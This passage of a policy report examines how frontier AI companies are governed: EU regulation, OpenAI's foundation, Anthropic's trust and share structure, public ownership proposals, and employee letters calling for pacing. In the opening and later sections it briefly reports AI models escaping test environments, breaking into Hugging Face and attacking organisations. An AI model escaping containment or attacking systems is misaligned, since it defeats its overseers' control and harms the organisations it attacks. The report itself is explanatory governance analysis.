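The Commission has not yet used these powers to punish a frontier developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the inquiry as a test of the AI Act. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that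 formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had not opened by 6 December, and that the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, so it may not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. A year earlier, Torchio and Goodger had warned of a related weakness in the code, which lacked measures to reduce the risks of models that developers were still testing or using only internally. If a model can escape during testing, a regulator whose powers start when the model goes on sale may act too late.

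### How ordinary consultations compare

Governments more often consult the public by publishing a paper and inviting comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three such consultations on AI. They classified the people and organisations that responded, examined how each government publicised the consultation and what it did afterwards, and placed each consultation on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide.

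| Country and subject | Open for comments | Responses | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, models with openly available weights | About five weeks in 2024 | 326 | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, a national AI roadmap | Nine days in 2024 | 73 | A final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content |
| Australia, safe and responsible AI | Nine weeks in 2023 | 510 | A published response and a temporary expert group |

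Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none was truly responsive. In Colombia, the clearest case, the ministry said it had analysed the comments carefully and used them to improve the roadmap, but the final document did not identify any resulting changes. The American questionnaire had 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

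The verdict on Australia seems harsh. Its government explained how comments had led it to set up the expert group, which advised on safeguards for AI until September 2024. The study's method cannot rule out that the government would have set up such a group anyway, but it cannot show that comments had no influence either. Aaronson and Moreno also complain that less than 1% of each population responded. In the United States, 1% would be more than three million comments, which no agency could read properly.

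The EU's turnout was unexceptional for its size, with 1,400 participants, or about three per million inhabitants, compared with about nineteen per million in Australia and one per million in the United States. But participants saw three drafts before the final text and could check what had changed. Campaigners spotted the downgrading of discrimination within weeks and had time to object, whereas Colombians who commented on the roadmap next saw it as a finished document.

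### Unions and the standards that come next

The code is meant to serve until Europe has technical standards for these models. The Commission has entrusted two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, with writing the AI Act's standards, and Torchio and Goodger expect the work to take up to three years.

Trade unions complain that they have little influence in standards organisations. In Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), Claes-Mikael Ståhl of the European Trade Union Confederation writes that unions are "often outvoted" even though they may represent millions of workers. He argues that companies designed these bodies for their own use and that many companies pay to take part, while unions cannot afford the staff to follow all the standards that affect their members. His immediate concern was the International Organization for Standardization's plan to write standards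 for AI at work. The AI Act makes employers inform workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace, but a standard could settle how closely software may monitor a warehouse packer before the packer's union can negotiate. Ståhl wants to leave such questions to collective bargaining.

His confederation sponsored the article, and he gives no voting figures. But Corporate Europe Observatory has made a similar complaint about the AI Act's standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* shows that her inquiry into that complaint was still under way after the Commission replied in February 2026. If the complaints are right, companies may have an even greater advantage in writing the lasting standards than they had in drafting the temporary code.

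## Trusts, foundations and boards that control AI companies

A code of practice restrains an AI company from outside, but a company can also restrain itself by giving someone other than its investors the power to choose its directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Shareholders can vote out directors who hold back a profitable model because they think it is dangerous, so a promise to put safety first lasts only as long as shareholders support it.

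OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations* under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law protects directors who give up some profit, but it does little to make them do so. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, and people harmed by a model cannot. Both companies have therefore let a body meant to serve the mission choose most or all of their directors. OpenAI uses a foundation, and Anthropic uses a trust.

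### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's original arrangement looked stronger than either of these. A non-profit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and the non-profit's directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but could not elect any directors. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to do so. But four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

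In those four days the board appointed two interim chief executives in succession while investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

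The directors could have refused to take Altman back, and no court would have forced them to. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to its technology. If nine in ten employees had left for Microsoft, they could have gone on building much the same models at a company with ordinary shareholders. According to the staff letter, the board had told managers that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position is coherent if destroying the company stops dangerous work, but in this case the work would probably have continued at Microsoft.

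The employees had mixed motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. Employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. They overrode a board that was supposed to provide caution, whereas staff at AI companies have since used letters and resignations mostly to ask for more of it.

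An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Many more of the staff might have been willing to stay if the directors could have shown them evidence of a serious danger. Still, the outcome fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because OpenAI needed its researchers and Microsoft's computers but could replace its directors in an evening. If AI systems did most of the research, staff would have much less power to reinstate or stop a chief executive by threatening to leave.

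### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control over the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had also sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, but in March a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial. The attorneys general had more influence than the lawsuit because OpenAI wanted an assurance that they would not object.

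The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, holds 26% of the business, according to Stokel-Walker. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation may appoint and remove every director, which an ordinary shareholder with 26% could not do alone. The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

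Delaware's attorney general obtained related terms that require the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the safety committee's chair, did not sit on the commercial board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, already met this condition. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

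These terms have more force than a company's own promise because two elected officials can act if OpenAI breaks them. But they depend on the foundation's willingness to use its powers, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation has a similar conflict because its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. A decision that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the foundation $13 billion it could have spent on charity.

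The order of decisions also favours release. An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can stop a release only if it learns of the problem in time and steps in. None of the new terms prevents staff from threatening to take their work elsewhere, as they did in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and shares

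Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The trust now has that power. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it added a special share for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October for the public offering, sets out five classes of stock.

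| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Members of the public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
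| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. It also decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including proposals from shareholders. Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow the split in Class A shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

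Anthropic designed the structure to limit investors' influence. After the sale, and before a small dilution, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, yet neither can vote on general matters. But the founders are investors too, and each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this, which would still leave about $4 billion.

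The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats, but one was empty when the company filed. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees appoint one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, whose members include Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president.

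The founders lose control once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then presumably decide the general vote. But they could not replace the board quickly, because the directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power has no end date, so it should become relatively more important as founders leave.

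An older dispute is over whether others can take that power away. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. The blogger loops (2026) later examined the charter in force shortly before the sale and reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and that converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any other way to remove the trust's power had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

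In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders therefore can't do it alone, but their need for employee support gives the trust little protection in a crisis like OpenAI's, when almost all the staff took the chief executive's side.

### If the trustees wanted to delay a model

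Suppose Anthropic's managers want to start selling a new model next month, but the trustees read the test results and think the company should wait six months.

Anthropic's trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose and remove four directors. The board supervises management and could tell it to wait, but the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board.

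Assume that the three directors whom the founders elect all oppose the delay. The result then depends on the trust's four.

| The trust's directors | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree with the trustees | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One seat is vacant and the other three agree | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and releases the model |
| One of the four disagrees | 3 | 4 | Release, unless the trustees replace that director in time |

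The middle row uses the tie-breaking rule in the charter that loops examined, which the new charter may have changed. The vacancy is based on a real one. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October. If they took five months to replace a dissenting director, the model would already have been on sale for four months. They could presumably appoint a temporary replacement much faster, but they would have to be willing to dismiss someone for exercising independent judgement.

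If the trustees get their four votes, they win the formal contest, because the founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors. Investors also could not easily force the company to give way by withholding money. According to Zinner, $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or an average of about $35 billion every six months. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, and it would still earn money from its existing models.

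If the founders lost, they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, or resign and invite the staff to follow. Many employees would lose money from a long delay, and Amazon, Google or another rival would gladly hire them. The board could dismiss a chief executive who refused to wait, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days. Managers would also argue that a delay made nobody safer because competitors would release similar models anyway. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that helps create its own successors.

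The trustees would probably win a dispute over a short delay if they had a full set of loyal directors and evidence that persuaded the staff. They would probably lose if the delay was long, if the danger was hard to demonstrate, or if the founders made it a question of confidence in their leadership. The trustees have one advantage over OpenAI's old board because they can act without dismissing anybody. A quiet vote to wait six months is much less likely to cause a revolt than suddenly removing a popular chief executive.

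All this assumes that the trustees want to intervene. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which seems fair given its members. But two of the directors it chose, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust's appointees should at least hear about a dangerous model.

### Whether the trustees represent the public

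The trust protects Anthropic from investors. A fund that wanted faster releases at a company with ordinary shares could gather votes and elect directors who agreed. The same fund could not win control of Anthropic's board even if it bought every Class A share on the market.

But the public has no more power over the trust than investors do. It cannot elect or remove the trustees and has no right to be heard. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who have since chosen the rest. The trust is at L0 on the Democracy Levels scale because no democratic process informs the trustees' choices. Under the trust's original terms, the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders could take action to enforce it, but the people it was meant to benefit could not.

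One defence is that independent experts can serve the public without consulting it. Central banks work like this, and one of the trustees used to run the most powerful one. Politicians tend to cut interest rates before an election, so many countries leave the decision to unelected officials. Perhaps decisions about dangerous models also need people who can read confidential test results and ignore both the share price and the polls.

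Anthropic's trustees are less accountable to the public than Bernanke was. The US president nominated him to the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress could have changed the law that gave him his powers. He testified in public about his decisions. If Anthropic's trustees approved a reckless release, voters could not hold them responsible at an election. OpenAI's foundation has a slightly better claim to public control, because voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who obtained its safety terms. But few of those voters choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on AI, so the connection is weak.

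Anthropic could narrow the gap while staying insulated from investors. For example, it could publish the full trust agreement and the trustees' reasons for important decisions, or let a citizens' assembly choose one or two trustees. With even a single elected or randomly chosen trustee, the others would have to explain their decisions to someone they had not picked, though that trustee would not control the company.

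### Public and cooperative ownership

A more radical answer is to change who owns AI. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, want workers, communities and public institutions to build and own AI's infrastructure. Their examples include MIDATA, a Swiss platform whose members decide together whether researchers may use their health data, and Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities trained on publicly owned computers. In Kenya, a cooperative of content moderators and data labellers is exploring whether its members can build models they own.

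Scholz and Esposito's best precedent is the rural American communities that used federal loans in the 1930s to build their own electricity networks. Cooperatives still supply about 42 million people. But a small AI model cannot do what a frontier model does, whereas a village could run a power line roughly as well as a city company. Scholz and Esposito accept that the cooperative computing projects are experimental and modest in scale. ICDE's *Beyond Democracy Theater* (2025), an announcement for an event at a research institute on cooperatives, adds that worker-owned projects still depend on a market where a few companies control the data, computing power and capital.

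Money is the main obstacle to cooperatives building frontier AI. Cooperatives have about a billion members worldwide, according to Scholz and Esposito, so each member would have to contribute $117 to match what Anthropic kept from one share sale. A cooperative that reached the frontier would still face the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and its members might vote to move fast to protect their savings. For now, cooperatives can give people control over the systems they use, such as a tool for dementia care, but they have no effect on how fast anyone builds more powerful ones.

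One Project, an organisation that the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein co-founded, aims at the frontier companies directly. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* makes four claims on the public's behalf:

- **Rules:** citizens' assemblies would set limits that bind every AI company.
- **Incentives:** governments would buy AI that serves goals the public has chosen, or license companies on condition that they work towards those goals.
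- **Wealth:** the public would receive a share of the gains from AI in every industry and decide together how to spend it.
- **Ownership:** the public would hold a governing stake in AI companies above a certain size.

A Global AI Assembly would put these claims into practice. One Project models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Citizens would decide on goals and unacceptable risks, and a technical body would turn their decisions into standards. Governments would do most of the enforcing, by controlling advanced chips and using existing laws, taxes and the public's shares. The proposal is much closer to L3 than anything the companies have tried.

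One Project overstates some of its evidence. It calls the recommendations of France's climate convention binding, but they were not. The IAEA is also a less encouraging model than it seems, because governments run it and it cannot enforce its rules itself. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

Acquiring the shares would be hard too. KSL reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, and at that valuation a 51% stake would cost $765 billion. Even that would not buy control, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote and the trust would still elect most of the board. A government would have to change the law or get the founders' consent. One Project thinks the most likely opportunity is a crisis in which an AI company needs a bailout and has to give up shares in return. That could work, but the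 government would have to wait until a company was weak, and AI companies may be most dangerous when they are doing well.

Public owners may also want to race. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons programmes outright and built tens of thousands of warheads. A government with a stake in an AI company would gain tax revenue, dividends and military power from its success. One Project says the public's revenue would grow as AI transformed more of the economy, but that growing revenue would also give voters a financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development. An assembly that owned shares in the companies it regulated would lose money whenever it restrained them.

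One Project answers the objection that China would race ahead by saying that its plan needs only the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips. Those countries already cooperate on export controls, so they could probably slow a Chinese rival. They would still have to slow themselves, and the further ahead they were, the more tempting it would be to keep going.

The danger of abuse is greater still. One Project says that a publicly owned company must not answer to whoever won the last election, and suggests tools such as *golden shares*, which give their holder a veto over certain decisions. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, but President Trump controls its veto. As an example of arbitrary power, One Project cites the US Department of War, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to remove safeguards from its model. A government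 that owned Anthropic and controlled its board would not have needed to threaten the company, because it could have replaced the directors.

An independent public trust might resist such orders if courts protected it and the government obeyed their rulings. But someone would have to choose its trustees, and a president who wanted the safeguards removed would have reason to influence that choice.

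## AI company employees who ask for limits on AI

AI companies can ignore the public more easily than they can ignore their own researchers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire those who do. Researchers also see test results and internal disputes that outsiders learn about months later, if at all. When they warn that their work is dangerous, critics can't easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to technology, since many of these researchers own shares that would lose value if governments took the warning seriously.

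Employees who resign in protest may be more credible, but they can no longer put pressure on the company by refusing to work. Those who stay keep this leverage but have usually signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in November 2023 to get their chief executive reinstated.

### Google in 2018 and the right to warn

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The signatories made up less than 5% of the workforce, but meeting their demand would cost Google little. Press reports put the contract's initial value at about $9 million, though Google hoped it would lead to much more.

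Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making the concession. Its competitors were already selling AI to the military, which gave it a simpler reason than the one Kulveit and colleagues would expect, that a company takes back such promises as it comes to need its staff less.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to talk about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They wanted AI companies to stop making staff promise not to criticise them, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Until a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of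 shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had refused. The Spokesman-Review quotes him as saying that he left OpenAI because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list posted that day by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total reached 1,224 a day later, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 in early August.

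The newsletter thezvi reproduces the letter's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, AI could advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society may then need to slow development, but competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone, and nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

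The employees want the option of a pause later, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the list that a method of slowing down must exist before a crisis, because nobody could safely invent one during it.

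This modest request attracted people with very different views about AI. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, signed although he thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for preparing to slow down, but is weak evidence of how many signatories would support a proposed slowdown.

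Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. The statement opens with the claim that a much better future is possible but not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who begin by praising the commute it could provide. He also doubted that the statement's "security measures" and "oversight" would restrain AI systems that could improve themselves. Stronger wording would presumably have attracted fewer signatures, but with wording this vague, a government could fund a few research projects and say that it had done what the employees asked.

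Other critics questioned the signatories' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair challenge to an executive, but an engineer can't stop a company, and one company stopping does not stop the others. Some also suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. The statement proposes no rules, so this objection will be easier to judge once someone proposes specific ones.

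### Whether this was a workers' demand

Unusually for a chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the employees' petition, along with several of his co-founders. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Anthropic had also taken this position before its staff published theirs. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. About three-quarters of the original signatories worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, so most were publicly agreeing with their employer. The signatories asked nothing of their employers. The US government would do all the work, and the companies would get a way to slow down without any of them falling behind the others.

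At Meta, the statement was closer to a protest. Meta's chief scientist signed it on the day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, which also suggests that some were not just agreeing with management. Some may have valued their privacy, but others probably feared for their careers.

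*Pacing the Frontier* also had limited support among employees, despite its famous signatories. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The proportion was probably higher among researchers, since those staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters. But the signatories made no threats, whereas the OpenAI employees who got Altman reinstated had the support of over 90% of the company's staff and credibly threatened to leave.

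### Promises and acts after July

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), five state legislators who had sponsored such laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on AI companies on 3 September to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. They said the framework was no substitute for government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

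Nine days later, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace its work, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

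None of them said how much AI development should slow down. Their most concrete commitment was to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised without waiting for its rivals. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes teams with offices, badges and company laptops. These teams could tell the public if a company broke its safety rules, but they could not make it train models more slowly.

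Amodei left the actual limits to agreements between companies and governments. He thought rival countries could most feasibly agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons. He thought tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

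The companies had already taken a few steps without an agreement. OpenAI paused some model training after the Hugging Face breach and said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training too. These pauses delayed the companies' own work, so they are better evidence of concern than any statement. They also show, in reply to Sinofsky, that a company can stop for a while when it wants to. But each company decided for itself when to start again. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at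 maximum speed for much longer".

The US government did not take up the employees' request. Trump called the people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Some members of Congress were more sympathetic, including Gottheimer (2026), who backed the statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. But Congress as a whole remained divided and inactive in mid-September, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

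On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several technology companies, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the results. The accord left open the possibility that these steps might later become law. Trump called it "morally binding", but in practice it was advisory. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Auditors may well make the companies more careful, but the employees had asked for a way to slow the whole industry, and the accord did not provide one.

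Competition law was also an obstacle. Agreements between rival companies to produce less usually hurt customers, so they are suspect under US antitrust law. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the claim that the alleged agreement could hurt paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that the companies would need a legal waiver to coordinate on pace, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

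In October the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Law360 reported the administration's reaction in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion has some basis, since a broad exemption could also cover agreements unrelated to safety. A narrower one could cover only training limits that a regulator had approved and inspectors could check.

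By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). They still disagreed about how to measure the pace of improvement and when to slow down. Sharing it would help with a future agreement, but nothing yet required either company to act on the data.

It is unclear how much of this the employees caused. The Hugging Face breach had already alarmed Altman, and Amodei held much the same views before he signed. The statement probably made those views easier to express, because companies could no longer dismiss them as the odd opinions of one rival.

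### Asking an employer to refuse

Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI asked more of their companies in an earlier letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They signed it in February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to remove safeguards from its model. The signatories asked their executives to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. They warned that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

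Any company that refused could lose government contracts, so this was much more clearly a demand by workers on their employers. It was also less successful, as OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. OpenAI said the agreement included limits on both uses, but critics doubted that the wording would hold. The letter had described the problem correctly. OpenAI might have decided differently if staff at two companies had jointly promised to stop work, but they had not organised such a promise.

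### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was one of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. He resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation attracted far more public attention than his signature had. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

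On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the EU's code of practice, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for this advice. A safety researcher also makes a company look responsible, and a safer model is easier to sell. People who leave can work for a regulator or speak freely.

The case against resigning is that it leaves fewer objectors inside the company. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 100 of whom would object to a reckless release. If 50 of them resign, the company loses 1% of its workforce and half of its potential objectors. Resigning is also a poor bargaining tool, since the employer can no longer keep the person by changing course. OpenAI's staff had more power in 2023 because they offered to stay if the board gave way. Fifty employees who threatened to leave unless the company delayed a model would probably have more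 influence over its release than fifty who had already left, though they would need to be willing to carry out the threat.

### Whistleblower protection

Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI company employees who report dangers. Its author is Scott Wiener, one of the five legislators who called for a pacing framework. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition includes loss of control. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously and give them monthly updates on their report.

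The new law partly provides the right to warn, because employees can report a danger even if it isn't illegal. But the strongest protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might have to rely on older laws. The new law doesn't protect people who go to the press either, although the 2024 letter called for protecting this as a last resort.

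The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, which partly makes up for the protections that the final code of practice left out. It offers less protection to employees who report dangers that don't break any rule. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

Whistleblowers could also make an agreement on pacing easier to verify. If 200 employees know that their company has secretly started a forbidden training run, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The real figure could be much lower because colleagues influence one another. A company could also reduce the chance by telling fewer people. If only ten knew, it would be about 18%, still assuming they act independently.

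### Unions as a brake on a race

Whistleblowers can reveal a danger but need somebody else to stop it, whereas a union can call a strike. A union with members at every frontier developer could also demand the same limit from all of them at once, so that no company would fall behind the others by agreeing. A contract would make the limit binding for as long as the contract lasted.

Unions in AI companies are still far from being able to negotiate limits on AI. Google does not have to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union, which its employees founded in 2021, because the union lacks majority support across the company. In 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly to protest against military contracts and Google's decision to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

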